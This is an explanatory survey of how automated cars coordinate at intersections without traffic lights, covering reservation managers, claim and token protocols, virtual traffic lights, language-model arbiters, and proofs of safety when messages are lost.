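# How coordination protocols among AI agents fail without human arbitration: evidence from signal-free intersections

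## Intersections without traffic lights as a case of machine coordination

A signal-free intersection is a road crossing where automated vehicles coordinate by radio instead of obeying traffic lights or signs. Researchers have worked on such crossings since at least 2004, mostly in simulation, and physical trials remain small. *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (Farina, Todisco et al., 2026) describes earlier field trials as typically involving two or three vehicles and a single crossing. In the paper's own demonstration, four one-tenth-scale model cars ran for more than an hour without a collision, stopping when their batteries ran out.

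Suppose two automated cars approach an intersection without traffic lights at 50 kilometres an hour, car A from the south and car B from the east, each 40 metres from the point where their paths meet. Both will reach it in a little under three seconds. Before entering, A must establish that B will not be there at the same time. A's cameras and radar can measure B's position and speed, but not what B will do next, which may depend on what A does. A therefore needs a commitment, either from B or from a third party that both cars obey, and some reason to rely on it.

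The program that drives each car is an agent, which perceives, decides and acts on its own. Other agents carry out tasks on a computer. A coordination protocol is the set of rules for which messages agents exchange and what each message permits or forbids. Human arbitration means that a person decides between agents when they conflict or are unsure. A police officer may do this when the lights fail at an ordinary crossing, by waving one stream of traffic through, but a signal-free crossing has no such officer.

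In a central design, one agent takes the officer's place and decides for all the others at that crossing. Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, described a version that many later ones build on. A driver agent, the program that controls one car and negotiates for it, requests a reservation from the intersection manager, a program at the crossing. A reservation is permission to occupy stated parts of the crossing at stated times. In a decentralized design there is no manager, and A and B settle the order between themselves. Zhong, Nejad and Lee (2020), in *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management*, call this arrangement "distributed" and keep "decentralized" for systems with several hubs, such as lead cars that negotiate for the cars behind them. They also name the main worry about central designs, that everything at the crossing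 depends on one machine. Dresner and Stone gave the same reason for not letting a central computer steer every car, though their scheme still leaves one manager at each crossing.

### Safety and liveness

The usual terms for describing a protocol's guarantees come from the theory of concurrent programs. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. For cars A and B, the obvious safety property is that they never occupy the same part of the crossing at the same time, and the obvious liveness property is that each eventually gets across.

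If two cars at an intersection both follow the rule "never enter", no lost message, broken sensor or lie can make them collide in the crossing. The rule is perfectly safe but useless, because neither car ever gets across. The same is true of software in general. According to the newsletter Computer Things, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. A claim that a coordination protocol is safe therefore means little unless one also knows how much the protocol lets the agents do.

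A simulation can catch a safety violation because it happens at a definite moment, but a liveness violation has no such moment, since a car that has waited ten minutes might still cross in the eleventh. Lamport also stressed that concurrent programs can interleave their steps in too many ways to test them all, and he argued that a program without a proof would probably contain subtle errors.

Dresner and Stone's first simulator caused a liveness failure by not letting cars accelerate inside the crossing. A car that had slowed down while waiting for a reservation crossed slowly and held its part of the crossing for longer, which made the next car slow down even more. The system had time to recover in light traffic, but in heavy traffic the crossing eventually seized up, even though the reservations still kept the cars apart. Dresner and Stone called this deadlock, a term that strictly means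 a state in which every agent waits for another and none can proceed.

### What can go wrong

Now give A and B a sensible protocol. A asks to go first, B agrees, and A enters only after B's agreement arrives.

The mildest fault is a lost message. If B's reply is lost, A slows down and asks again. In Dresner and Stone's protocol, a car waits by default and does not treat the space as its own until it receives a confirmation, so a lost request or confirmation causes a delay but not a collision. If cars treated the lack of a reply as permission to proceed, the same lost message could cause a crash.

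A late message is worse than a lost one because it looks valid. At 50 kilometres an hour, a report of B's position that is half a second old is wrong by about seven metres. While A waits, it cannot tell whether a reply is late or lost, so it needs a deadline and a rule for what to do when the deadline passes. Farina and colleagues give each car a stretch of road in which to finish negotiating. In their design, a car that leaves this stretch without an agreement triggers a return to ordinary right-of-way rules. Their demonstration used a simpler fallback in which all four cars stop.

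A participant can also stop working. *The Consensus Problem in Fault-Tolerant Computing* (Barborak, Malek and Dahbura, 1993) ranks the faults of networked computers by difficulty and puts a crash below lost and late messages. Its classes are nested, so a machine that has halted is a special case of a machine that misses its deadlines. The ranking arguably changes on a road, because while a halted computer does nothing more, a car that halts in the middle of the crossing stays in the space that other cars have reserved.

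A malfunctioning participant keeps sending messages on time and in the correct form, but with false information. B's positioning system, for example, might place it ten metres behind its true position. The error is unintentional, and B reports the same wrong position to everyone, so other cars or a roadside camera can compare it with what they observe.

Participants that lie are the hardest to deal with. Engineers call any misbehaviour, including telling different lies to different agents, a Byzantine fault. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 2019; first published in 1982), in which generals surrounding a city must agree on a plan by messenger while traitors among them send conflicting reports. At a crossing, B could promise A that it will yield and tell a third car, C, that it is about to go. Barborak and colleagues state that if *t* participants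 may lie and messages carry no signatures, the honest ones can be sure of agreeing only when there are at least 3*t* + 1 participants. Tolerating one liar therefore takes at least four cars, one more than in this example. Unforgeable signatures remove this limit because B can no longer misquote A to C. But B can still sign a false statement about its own position, since a signature shows only who sent a message.

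A human driver falls outside this scale because nothing has broken down, but the person cannot receive the messages. The same is true of pedestrians and cyclists. Engineers speak of mixed traffic when human-driven and automated vehicles use the same crossing. Dresner and Stone pointed out that their policy for automated cars would leave any human driver stuck at a red light indefinitely, and they designed a second policy that kept working lights for people. Another approach is to detect human-driven cars with sensors. *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a test in which four automated model cars and one human-driven one entered a crossing together. Roadside sensors had to detect the human-driven car, and the controller went back to managing the others once it had cleared. The sensing was less steady than the radio messages, so the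 controller tracked the human-driven car less reliably than the automated ones.

### Why researchers wanted to remove the lights

A traffic light avoids most of these difficulties because it does not depend on messages from the cars. However, a car may wait at a red light when nothing is coming the other way, and the intersection is idle for part of every cycle. *Revisiting Street Intersections Using Slot-Based Systems* (Tachet, Santi et al., 2016) puts this idle time at five to eight seconds per phase change. Changing the light more often shortens the wait at red but increases the total idle time.

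Tachet and colleagues used queuing theory to compare a fixed-cycle light with a scheme that gives each car its own time slot at the crossing of two single-lane roads. When cars arrived at 0.3 per second, the average delay was 5.45 seconds with the light and 1.05 seconds with slots assigned in order of arrival. At 0.49 cars per second, close to the light's limit, the average delays were 99.76 and 5.06 seconds. Serving cars in order of arrival raised the crossing's capacity only marginally. Capacity approached double that of the light only when the controller grouped cars from the same road into batches, because two cars that follow each other need a smaller gap than two whose paths cross.

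Dresner and Stone's simulations were at least as favourable. In traffic that had overwhelmed every light they tested, a simple version of their system added less than a tenth of a second to the average trip. Later results were more mixed. Zhong and colleagues describe a simulation by Levin and others of a main road with five signalized crossings, in which traffic lights outperformed a first-come, first-served rule at all but the lowest level of demand. When the same group simulated the street grid of downtown Austin, Texas, the reservation system cut total travel time by more than half, apparently because drivers could spread out over parallel streets. The case for removing the lights is therefore strong on delay, but much of the rest depends on the road layout and the priority rule.

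Dresner and Stone also wrote down what a replacement for the traffic light would have to achieve. They set eight requirements:

1. Autonomy. Each vehicle remains an agent in its own right, because control of everything from one place would need enormous computing power and could fail at a single point.
2. Low communication complexity. Agents send few messages with little in them, which protects privacy and leaves room for measures that make delivery more reliable.
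3. Sensor realism. The system relies only on sensors that already exist.
4. Protocol standardization. All agents use one simple, open protocol, so that a new manufacturer can join without knowing how anyone else's software works.
5. No deadlock or starvation. Every vehicle that approaches eventually crosses, even if the others would do better by leaving it stranded.
6. Incremental deployability. The system works at a few crossings and with few automated cars, and each further step of adoption improves it.
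7. Safety. Vehicles that follow the protocol never collide in the crossing, gross malfunctions and extraordinary events aside, and this holds even if all communication fails.
8. Efficiency. Vehicles get across with as little added travel time as possible.

According to Dresner and Stone, lights and stop signs already meet every requirement except efficiency, so a new system must be faster while still meeting the others. Safety is the most demanding requirement, because a lost message may make somebody ten seconds late but must never cause a collision. If the radio stays dead, this rule conflicts with the ban on starvation. Cars without permission must stay out of the intersection, so they will never cross unless they can fall back on something else, such as their own sensors and the ordinary rules of the road.

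The safety guarantee also covers only vehicles that follow the protocol, so it excludes those that send false information. Dresner and Stone knew that a car could misreport its position, so they had their manager estimate it from the car's stated arrival time and speed, reasoning that cars have no incentive to misstate those. That assumption is reasonable for a car simply travelling to its destination, but much less so for one controlled by an attacker.

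Much of the later research assumed good communication. *A Robust Cooperative Vehicle Coordination Framework for Intersection Crossing* (2025) argues that most studies assume accurate information about every vehicle and ideal updates, and that only a few have developed strategies robust to worse conditions. Papers that offer a remedy tend to stress the gap they fill, but this one appeared seventeen years after Dresner and Stone had asked for safety even when communication fails completely.

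### Why the case is informative about AI agents

Cars at a crossing belong to different owners, and Dresner and Stone expected each car to act in its own interest and minimize its travel time, distance and fuel use. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents fail to cooperate despite having the same goal, from conflict, in which they fail to cooperate because their goals differ. Both can occur at a crossing, because two cars both want to avoid a crash but disagree about who goes first. AI agents that work for different clients are in much the same position when they need the same file, appointment or block of computing time and only one can have it.

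The decisions also come too fast for a person to make. In some of Dresner and Stone's simulations, five cars a second arrived at a single intersection. In other settings, people might be able to keep up but still be replaced. Hammond and colleagues expect autonomous agents to have a competitive advantage over systems that keep a human in the loop.

*LIDSA* (Lakas, Ferrag and Debbah, 2026) used a large language model, in place of a human officer, to decide which cars should yield at a simulated signal-free crossing. The model could take several seconds to answer, which was too slow for cars that needed control more than once a second. LIDSA therefore consulted the model when cars were still 400 metres away, which left about 14 seconds before its decision had to take effect at 200 metres. It also stored the model's decisions for reuse in similar situations and left the speed commands to a conventional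 program.

The comparison between cars at an intersection and AI agents on a computer network is limited. Cars obey known physics, exchange a handful of message types and can usually stop, but the agents may share none of these features. Each lesson from intersections therefore has to be tested against evidence from AI agents themselves.

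## How crossing protocols assign the right to enter

Protocols for signal-free intersections differ mainly in who decides the order of entry, whom the cars have to trust, and what a car does when it receives no message. Some of the designs below have a safe default, which is a harmless response to silence, such as waiting. In others, a car that receives no message drives on.

The reservation protocol went through several versions. In the 2004 version, which Dresner and Stone described in *Multiagent Traffic Management*, each car sent the crossing its arrival time, arrival speed, direction, top speed, acceleration and braking limits, and size. The crossing accepted or rejected the request. If it rejected the request, the car braked and sent the request again at the next step of the simulation, a fiftieth of a second later. Cars could not turn in this version. The 2008 version added turns and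 a fuller set of messages.

### Messages between car and manager

A driver agent first sends a Request. Its 15 fields give the car's arrival time, lane and speed, and which way it will turn. They also describe the car, including how quickly its front wheels can turn, in enough detail for the intersection manager to predict its path. One field marks an emergency vehicle, which gets priority, so Dresner and Stone wanted cryptographic protection against ordinary cars claiming to be one.

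The manager answers with a Confirm or a Reject. A Confirm contains a reservation number, a lane, an arrival speed, an arrival time with margins for being early or late, and a list of accelerations to follow inside the crossing. It guarantees that no cross traffic will interfere with the car as long as the car keeps to these terms. The terms may differ from the car's request, and the car must follow them unless it cancels. A Reject has a single field, which indicates whether the car must stop fully at the crossing before it asks again.

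A car with a reservation can send a Change-Request to ask for different terms, and it keeps the old ones if the manager refuses. It sends a Cancel to give up the reservation, or a Done to report that it has crossed. The manager acknowledges either message and frees the space. The protocol also includes an Emergency-Stop message for accidents inside the crossing.

Driver agents have no access to the manager's decision process, so a manager can change its priority rule without changes to the cars' software. For example, the manager could imitate a traffic light by answering each Request with the next green period, written as an arrival time with early and late margins.

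In *Autonomous Intersection Management*, Dresner (2009) revised the messages. A Request could now list several proposals in order of preference, and it also replaced the Change-Request. A Reject gave one of twelve reason codes, such as "no clear path", and the earliest time at which the manager would consider another request.

### Tiles and first come, first served

The manager divides the crossing into a grid of square tiles and records which car holds each tile at each moment. When a car sends a Request, the manager simulates its journey across the grid in small time steps and notes which tiles the car would cover at each step. If another car already holds one of those tiles at the same moment, the manager refuses the Request. Otherwise it reserves all of them for the car.

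In one example, a crossing ten metres square is divided into a grid of four tiles, with one lane in each direction and traffic driving on the right. Cars are five metres long and travel at 12.5 metres a second. Each car advances one tile in 0.4 seconds and occupies each tile for 0.8 seconds, from when its front bumper enters until its rear bumper leaves. Car A comes from the south and crosses the southeast tile, then the northeast one. Car B comes from the east and crosses the northeast tile, then the northwest one. A's Request reaches the manager first.

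| Request | Arrival | Southeast tile | Northeast tile | Northwest tile | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 s | 4.0–4.8 s | 4.4–5.2 s | not needed | Confirm |
| B, first try | 4.6 s | not needed | 4.6–5.4 s | 5.0–5.8 s | Reject |
| B, second try | 5.3 s | not needed | 5.3–6.1 s | 5.7–6.5 s | Confirm |

B's first request fails because A holds the northeast tile until 5.2 seconds. B slows down a little, requests a later arrival time and gets it. A car from the north would have needed only the two western tiles, so it could have crossed at the same time as A.

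"First come, first served" refers to the order in which requests reach the manager, not the order in which cars reach the crossing. If B had sent its request first, the manager would have granted its arrival at 4.6 seconds and refused A, although A would have reached the crossing 0.6 seconds earlier.

The real manager also adds safety margins, which the example leaves out. It adds time to each reservation because a car may be slightly early or late, and a small fixed amount of space to allow for steering errors. Tiles at the edge of the crossing get a longer time margin. Without it, a car going straight might leave the crossing just behind one that had slowed to turn, and be unable to stop in time.

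A finer grid lets more cars cross at once, but only if its rows line up with the lanes. On a road with two lanes each way, cars travelling in opposite directions both touch the middle row of a three-row grid, so they compete for its tiles even though their paths never meet. Dresner and Stone measured longer delays with a three-by-three grid than with a two-by-two one. Computation also grows with the square of the number of rows.

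### The deadlock and the blocked front car

The first simulator deadlocked because cars were not allowed to accelerate inside the crossing. As the deadlock worsened, the driver agents reserved such long periods that the records overflowed the computer's memory. The fix was to simulate each journey up to twice. The manager first assumes that the car accelerates to its top speed as soon as it enters. If that fails, it tries a constant speed, unless the car would arrive at less than 10 metres a second. A car that has stopped at the line can therefore cross only by accelerating, so it clears the crossing quickly.

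This fixed the deadlock but not a second fault, in which the front car of a queue could not get a reservation. When the front car slows down after a refusal, the cars behind it expect to speed up again soon, so they request early arrival times and sometimes reserve the tiles that the front car needs. They cannot use these reservations because the front car is in their way, and they eventually cancel. But by then other cars in the queue may have made new ones. The front car got across in the end, though sometimes only after many rounds of this.

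The obvious rule is to serve no car until the one in front of it has a reservation. However, the manager does not know who is in front, because cars do not report their positions. It can estimate a car's distance from two numbers in the Request, which Dresner and Stone call the reservation distance:

reservation distance = arrival speed × (arrival time − current time)

A car that plans to arrive in 4 seconds at 15 metres a second has a reservation distance of 60 metres. A car standing at the line has a reservation distance of 0 because it can enter at once.

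The manager keeps a distance limit for each lane, initially infinite, and refuses requests from beyond that limit without simulating them. If it simulates a request and refuses it, it lowers the limit to that car's reservation distance. If it grants a request, it resets the limit to infinity. When the manager refuses the standing car, the limit for that lane drops to 0. The manager then automatically refuses the car at 60 metres and every other car behind the standing car until the standing car has its reservation.

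The distance estimate assumes constant speed, so its main error is to overestimate the distance of cars that plan to accelerate. For example, a car 30 metres away and moving at 5 metres a second might plan to accelerate and arrive in 3 seconds at 15 metres a second, which gives it a reservation distance of 45 metres. This error helps because it makes a refusal more likely, and cars that plan to accelerate are the ones that take the front car's tiles. The rule is still a heuristic, because the limit stays at infinity until the manager has refused the front car once, and before then a car behind can get a reservation first.

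The protocol also limits how often a car may send requests. After refusing a request, the manager ignores new ones from that car for half a second or for half the time until its planned arrival, whichever is shorter. A car 4 seconds away must wait half a second, while a car at the line can send another request immediately.

In the reservation protocol, the manager alone decides which cars may enter. The protocol depends on the manager not promising the same tile to two cars for the same time, and on the cars describing themselves correctly and keeping to the terms of their reservations. The manager and the cars also need synchronized clocks, which Dresner expected satellite positioning to provide. A car without a reservation must treat silence from the manager as a refusal. If a car with a reservation goes silent, the manager keeps the reservation in place, so at worst some space goes unused.

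### Claims without a manager

Because a manager costs money and most intersections are small, VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone (2008), in *Replacing the Stop Sign*, designed a protocol in which cars communicate only with each other. A car sends a Claim message to announce that it intends to use the crossing, giving its lane, its turn, its arrival and exit times, and whether it has already stopped at the line. It sends a Cancel message to withdraw the claim. Cars repeat their messages continually because another car may come into radio range at any moment.

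An approaching car first only listens. At 75 metres from the crossing, it works out the earliest period that no existing claim rules out and begins to broadcast its own. It must do so for at least 0.4 seconds before it enters, and it may not enter while another claim dominates its own. A claim from a stopped car dominates any claim from a moving one. Otherwise, one claim dominates another if their paths cross, their times overlap and it has priority under these rules:

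1. If both cars are moving, the one with the earlier exit time goes first.
2. If both have stopped, the one on the right goes first, as at an ordinary four-way stop.
3. If neither is on the right, a car going straight goes before one that is turning.
4. If the tie remains, the car with the lower vehicle identification number goes first.

Cars A and B from the example would decide which goes first without replying to each other. While both are moving, A goes first because it will leave the crossing earlier. If both have stopped, B goes first because it comes from A's right.

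Each car decides for itself when to enter by applying the same rules to the claims it has heard, so it has to trust all the other cars. Cars sign their messages, but a signed claim can still be false. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues thought a car would have little reason to lie about its path or exit time, since it might be hit. But a moving car can gain priority over all other moving cars by claiming to have stopped. To address this, they proposed spot checks, much like speed traps.

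Without a manager, a car that receives no competing claim treats the crossing as free and enters, whereas a car under a manager waits if it receives no reply. A missed claim can therefore lead to a collision. Dresner acknowledged this in 2009 and relied on repeated broadcasts and spare radios to make missed claims unlikely.

His thesis also changed the entry rule to use the crossing more efficiently, but the new rule depends more on reliable radio communication. Suppose A's claim dominates B's, B's dominates C's, and A and C do not conflict. Under the 2008 rule, C waits for B even while B is waiting for A. Under the new rule, C may go because A's claim blocks B's. But if B has missed A's claim, the rule lets B go too, and B and C can collide even though C received every message.

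### Tokens and elected leaders

Rasche and Naumann proposed a design without a manager in the late 1990s. As Dresner and Stone describe it, every point where two paths cross has one token, and a car may enter the intersection only when it holds the tokens for all the points on its path. The cars decide who enters by passing tokens among themselves, and they have to trust each other not to copy tokens or enter without them.

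Tokens can cause deadlock. If four cars arrive from the four directions at the small crossing above and each takes the token for its first tile, each then needs a tile that the next car holds, and none can move. Rasche and Naumann included a priority scheme to prevent this. Dresner and Stone objected, among other things, that the scheme gave no guarantees and made no provision for human drivers. Nobody had shown that it worked with unreliable radio either. A car could also request a token only for immediate use, not for four seconds later, so it could not time its approach to arrive just as the point became free. Losing communication is safe while a car is still waiting for a token, but if a token holder stops answering, its point stays closed until some further rule reopens it.

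Virtual traffic lights replace the physical signal at an intersection with a light on a display inside the car, so people can use the system as long as their cars have the equipment. Ferreira and others proposed them in 2010, according to the survey *Unconventional Arterial Intersection Designs under Connected and Automated Vehicle Environment* (2018).

Zhang, Schmutz and colleagues (2018), in *Virtual Traffic Lights*, built a prototype from car radios and tablet computers. Cars broadcast their position, speed and heading ten times a second. When two cars detect a conflict, the cars elect a leader to act as the traffic light. The leader shows red to its own road and green to the other, and when the time is up it hands the role to a car on the road that is about to get red. In the version that *Virtual Windshields* (2014) describes, the leader stops at the crossing and picks its successor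 from the cars waiting at red. The leader therefore always waits while it leads, but it decides how long the other road's green lasts, so the protocol depends on the leader not cutting that green short.

Electing a leader is the difficult step. If two cars both act as leader, each shows green to the other's road. The 2018 survey calls the need for exactly one leader a major barrier to using the system. In *Leader selection in Vehicular Ad-hoc Networks* (2019), cars agreed on a single leader 98 per cent of the time. In the other 2 per cent of cases, the leader kept changing, and each change took less than a second. A second matters on a road because a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres in that time.

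A leader that detects no more conflicting cars gives its own road green and resigns by ending its broadcast. Silence therefore normally means that no light is needed. A radio failure also ends the broadcast, so the other cars cannot tell from silence alone whether the leader has resigned or its radio has failed. Cars also need to receive each other's messages early enough to elect a leader. At a Pittsburgh intersection with houses and trees between the two roads, Zhang and colleagues found that messages got through about once a second when both cars were 300 feet away, and about ten times a second from 250 feet. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers that last 250 feet in about five and a half seconds.

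### A shared order and individual speeds

In control engineering, *Decentralized Optimal Control of Connected Automated Vehicles at Signal-Free Intersections* (Zhang and Cassandras, 2019) divides the decision between a coordinator at the crossing and the cars. The coordinator gives each arriving car the next number in a queue, drawing lots if two arrive together, and the cars leave the crossing in that order. The coordinator also passes information between the cars, but each car calculates its own acceleration on the approach to keep both its travel time and its energy use low. The paper calls this design decentralized, although a single coordinator assigns the order.

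The numbers turn collision avoidance into limits on each car's timetable. A new car sorts the cars ahead of it in the queue into four groups: those it could run into from behind as it enters the crossing, those it could run into from behind as it leaves, those whose paths cross its own, and those it cannot hit. For a car *e* that it could run into on leaving, its own exit time must satisfy

exit time ≥ exit time of *e* + (safe distance ÷ exit speed of *e*)

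If *e* leaves at 10 metres a second and the safe distance is 10 metres, the new car must leave at least one second later. If two cars' paths cross, the cars must not be inside the crossing at the same time.

That last rule is stricter than tile reservation. In the earlier example, a car from the west with only A ahead of it could enter at 4.4 seconds under tile reservation, because A clears the southeast tile at 4.8, just as the second car gets there. Under the timetable rule, the second car has to wait until A has left the whole crossing, at 5.2 seconds. In return, each car needs data from only a few of the cars ahead of it and can calculate its own speed without a grid or a central simulation.

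Each car relies on the coordinator to number the cars consistently and on the cars ahead to keep to their timetables. The calculation needs the exit times of cars ahead and doesn't specify what a car should do if it hasn't received one, so the designer has to add a rule for that case. The calculation can also fail when no information is missing, for example if a car arrives already too close to the one in front. To handle this, Zhang and Cassandras either have the car restore a safe state as quickly as it can or add a stretch of road before the control zone where cars adjust their speed and spacing in advance.

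### Learned rules and language models

Several newer designs replace the written priority rule with a trained one. In *Digital Twin-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a roadside computer with an overhead view of the crossing to decide priority and send commands to the cars. They trained it on recorded driving, then refined it by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. They report failure rates below 0.03 per cent, but with at most three cars, so no more than three pairs could conflict.

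In all the earlier designs, a reader of the protocol can work out what a car will do when a message is missing, or at least see that no rule covers the case. In a learned design, the car's response to a missing message comes from training, and engineers have to test the system to discover it. *SIGN-MAPPO* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to cooperative driving over imperfect radio links. Including such links in training makes a good response more likely but does not guarantee it.

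Language models have been used in two ways at crossings. In LIDSA, Lakas and colleagues use one as a central arbiter. It assigns each approach road one of three roles: go, yield, or share the crossing at reduced speed when both queues are long. Ordinary code then converts the role into a speed. If the car with priority needs 8 seconds to reach and clear the crossing and the yielding car is 100 metres from its line, the code sets the yielding car's speed to 12.5 metres a second. If the model does not respond in time, its last valid decision stays in force, which is harmless only while the traffic still resembles the traffic on which that decision was based.

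The model has little freedom in deciding which vehicles enter. Emergency vehicles go first, and next, two long queues of similar weight share the right to enter. The remaining cases are decided by priority class, then waiting time, then queue pressure. Conventional code could apply these rules without error. In a preliminary test of five models, with 67 calls each, the model that Lakas and colleagues chose got 99.3 per cent of the logic right, and the weakest got 91.9 per cent.

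A separate program guards against the remaining mistakes. If two cars on conflicting paths occupy the same tile, it slows the later one to 2 metres a second until the tile is clear. Lakas and colleagues write that this prevents collisions, but as they describe it, the program acts when both cars are already on the tile. A reservation manager refuses the second car before it enters.

In the other role, each car has its own model and the models negotiate. In *A Vehicle-Infrastructure Multi-layer Cooperative Decision-making Framework* (2025), every car's model proposes a crossing order that favors that car's own safety and speed. Cars settle an order within small groups, and a roadside computer, which also uses a language model, then merges the groups' orders. The two stages are meant to prevent circular orders, in which A goes before B, B before C and C before A, the same kind of circle that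 blocks four cars holding one token each.

*CoLMDriver* (2025) has cars negotiate in natural language and turns the result into a path for each car. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a critic guides the exchange while the cars revise their proposed actions. *CoLMIN* (2026) also uses negotiation among several cars. It argues that earlier work on negotiating models mostly dealt with general dialogue and paid too little attention to conflicts that change as the cars move.

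Natural language lets people read the messages and might one day let human drivers take part. But a shared language does not by itself produce coordination. *CoopReflect* (Cui, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) found that driving agents struggled to coordinate when they only reasoned step by step before acting. They coordinated better after practising together and then discussing what had gone wrong.

Negotiating cars must trust each other's statements, as in the claim protocol, and must also understand them the same way. A Claim has a fixed meaning, so cars that receive it will draw the same conclusion. An offer such as "I'll let you go first" does not specify when it expires or whether it still holds if no answer comes. The 2026 survey concludes that deployment still requires a shared picture of the situation, aligned timing, a link to the vehicle's controls and separate safety checks. The older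 protocols largely included these in their message fields.

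## What can be proved about safety when messages may be lost

Dresner and Stone designed the reservation protocol so that a lost message could delay a car but not cause a crash. Lakas and colleagues describe first-come, first-served reservation as the basis for many later designs, so a good deal depends on whether this claim holds. The argument for it needs three conditions:

1. No car enters the crossing until it has received a Confirm, and it then keeps to the Confirm's terms.
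2. The manager never promises the same tile to two cars for the same time.
3. Every car without a Confirm can still stop before the line.

If two cars collide inside the crossing, they are on the same tile at the same time. By the first condition, each has received a Confirm for that tile at that time, so the manager must have promised it to both, which the second condition rules out. The third condition makes it possible to obey the first. This argument holds no matter how many messages are lost, because a car that doesn't receive a Confirm stays out of the crossing.

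The third condition also sets a deadline. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs about 19 metres to stop, so it must receive its Confirm at least 1.4 seconds before it would reach the line at that speed. *Distributed Algorithm for Collision Avoidance at Road Intersections* (Savic, Schiller and Papatriantafilou, 2017) uses the term "capture area" for the stretch of road where a car can no longer avoid entering the intersection. A car without permission breaks the rule as soon as it enters this area.

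### Losing each message in turn

In Dresner and Stone's protocol, the sender of every message makes the more cautious assumption about whether it arrived. A car assumes its Request did not arrive, and the manager assumes its Confirm did. The table goes through their published rules for each message.

| Lost message | Manager's record | What the car does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Nothing | Slows down and asks again | Delay |
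| Confirm of a Request | Tiles reserved | Slows down and asks again | Delay; tiles stay empty |
| Reject of a Request | No reservation | Slows down and asks again | Delay |
| Change-Request | Old reservation | Keeps to the old reservation | Car misses a better time |
| Reject of a Change-Request | Old reservation | Keeps to the old reservation | No harm |
| Confirm of a Change-Request | New reservation only | Keeps to the old reservation | Possible collision |
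| Cancel | Reservation still in place | Stays out | Tiles stay empty |
| Done | Reservation whose time has passed | Drives on | Outdated record |
| Acknowledge | No reservation | Stays out, or has already crossed | No harm |
| Emergency-Stop | Warning sent | Enters if it has a reservation | Possible collision with a wreck |

Most rows support the claim, but a lost Confirm can have worse consequences than one extra Request. In the main 2008 paper, a car has a reservation once it receives the Confirm. A companion paper, *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles* (Dresner and Stone, 2008), dates the reservation from when the manager sends the Confirm. If that message is lost, the manager has a reservation on record but the car does not. The rules allow a manager to ignore a Request from a car that already has a reservation, so a manager that always does this could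 leave the car waiting for some time, though the car would still be safe.

If the Confirm that answers a Change-Request is lost, two cars can end up on the same tile. In the earlier example with four tiles, car A was due to arrive at 4.0 seconds and held the northeast tile from 4.4 to 5.2. Suppose A asks to arrive at 3.0 seconds instead. The manager agrees, releases A's old tiles and sends a Confirm, which never arrives. Car B then asks to arrive at 4.6 seconds, and the manager grants it the northeast tile from 4.6 to 5.4. But A must follow the most recent Confirm it has received, which is the old one, so it still enters at 4.0 seconds. Both cars are then on the northeast tile from 4.6 to 5.2 seconds.

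Dresner and Stone write that "No collisions can occur due to lost messages", but their published rules permit this one. The second condition fails because the manager has cancelled a reservation that A still relies on. A simple fix is for the manager to keep the old tiles reserved until A sends a message containing the new reservation's number. This wastes some space but makes the safety argument valid again.

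Dresner and Stone allow for a lost Emergency-Stop message, since their safety requirement excludes gross malfunctions. After a crash, the intersection manager repeatedly sends only this message to all cars, but it must still assume that no car has received it.

The argument also relies on facts about the cars and the manager that no message can guarantee:

- Positions must be accurate to within the manager's safety margins.
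- Brakes must work, or a car without a Confirm cannot stay out.
- Participants must be honest. A car that understates its length gets too few tiles, and one that ignores a Reject can hit anybody.
- Clocks must agree, because a reservation is a promise about time.
- Cars must detect corrupted messages. Dresner and Stone rely on digital signatures for this, since a Confirm with the wrong arrival time would be worse than none.
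- The manager must keep its records. If it restarted with an empty list, it could promise tiles that cars already hold.

### A proof for a whole crossing

*A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols* (Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden, 2024) proves safety and liveness for intersections of any layout that have no manager. In each round of the model, the car at the front of each incoming lane either goes or stays, and the cars now at the front broadcast their current lane and the lane they want to leave by. Safety here means that two cars never make conflicting moves in the same round.

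They start from the rule that a car goes only if it knows that its move is safe. Here, a car "knows" this if the move is safe in every situation that fits what the car has sensed and received. A lost message leaves more situations possible, so it can only make the car more cautious.

The working protocol rotates priority through the incoming lanes, advancing by one lane each round. A car at the front of its lane goes through the lanes ahead of its own in that round's order and lists the moves that cars there might make. If it has received a broadcast from a lane, it adds the announced move unless that move conflicts with one already listed. If it has received none, it adds every move from that lane that is compatible with the list so far. The car then goes if its own move conflicts with nothing on the list.

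Suppose car A is at the front of the south lane and wants to go straight. This round, the north lane comes first and the south lane second. If a car in the north lane has announced that it will also go straight, A can go at the same time. If A has received nothing from the north lane, a car there might be about to turn left across A's path, so A waits. When the south lane comes first, A has no earlier lane to check and can go without having received any message. A car in another lane with a broken transmitter follows the same rule and keeps out of A's way.

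With four incoming lanes, a car at the front waits at most three rounds. If every transmitter fails, the lanes essentially take turns, as at a traffic light. Alpturer and colleagues proved that no other correct protocol with the same messages can consistently let additional cars go in the first round where the two protocols differ.

The proof covers permanent transmitter failures, called crashes in this literature, and transmitters that drop any number of broadcasts. It assumes that receivers work, although Alpturer and colleagues expect the method to extend to receiver failures. It also assumes that all cars can follow the rounds, that each car correctly senses its own lane and place in the queue, and that all the cars at the front are in radio contact with each other. Finally, it assumes that no car breaks down and blocks its lane, or departs from the protocol to get across sooner.

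Some central designs also have liveness proofs. Lu (2018), in *Safe and Efficient Intersection Control of Connected and Autonomous Intersection Traffic*, proved that one such algorithm avoids deadlock and starvation. Only the first car in each lane may send a request, which prevents the front car from being blocked, as happened in Dresner and Stone's first simulator. When two paths conflict, Lu's controller adjusts them and sends back a path that works.

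### The two generals

None of these arguments requires two cars to be certain that they agree, which is impossible over a channel that can lose messages. The computer scientist Jim Gray popularized the standard illustration, in which two generals on separate hills must attack together or not at all. Both are honest, unlike some of the Byzantine generals, but the enemy may capture their messengers.

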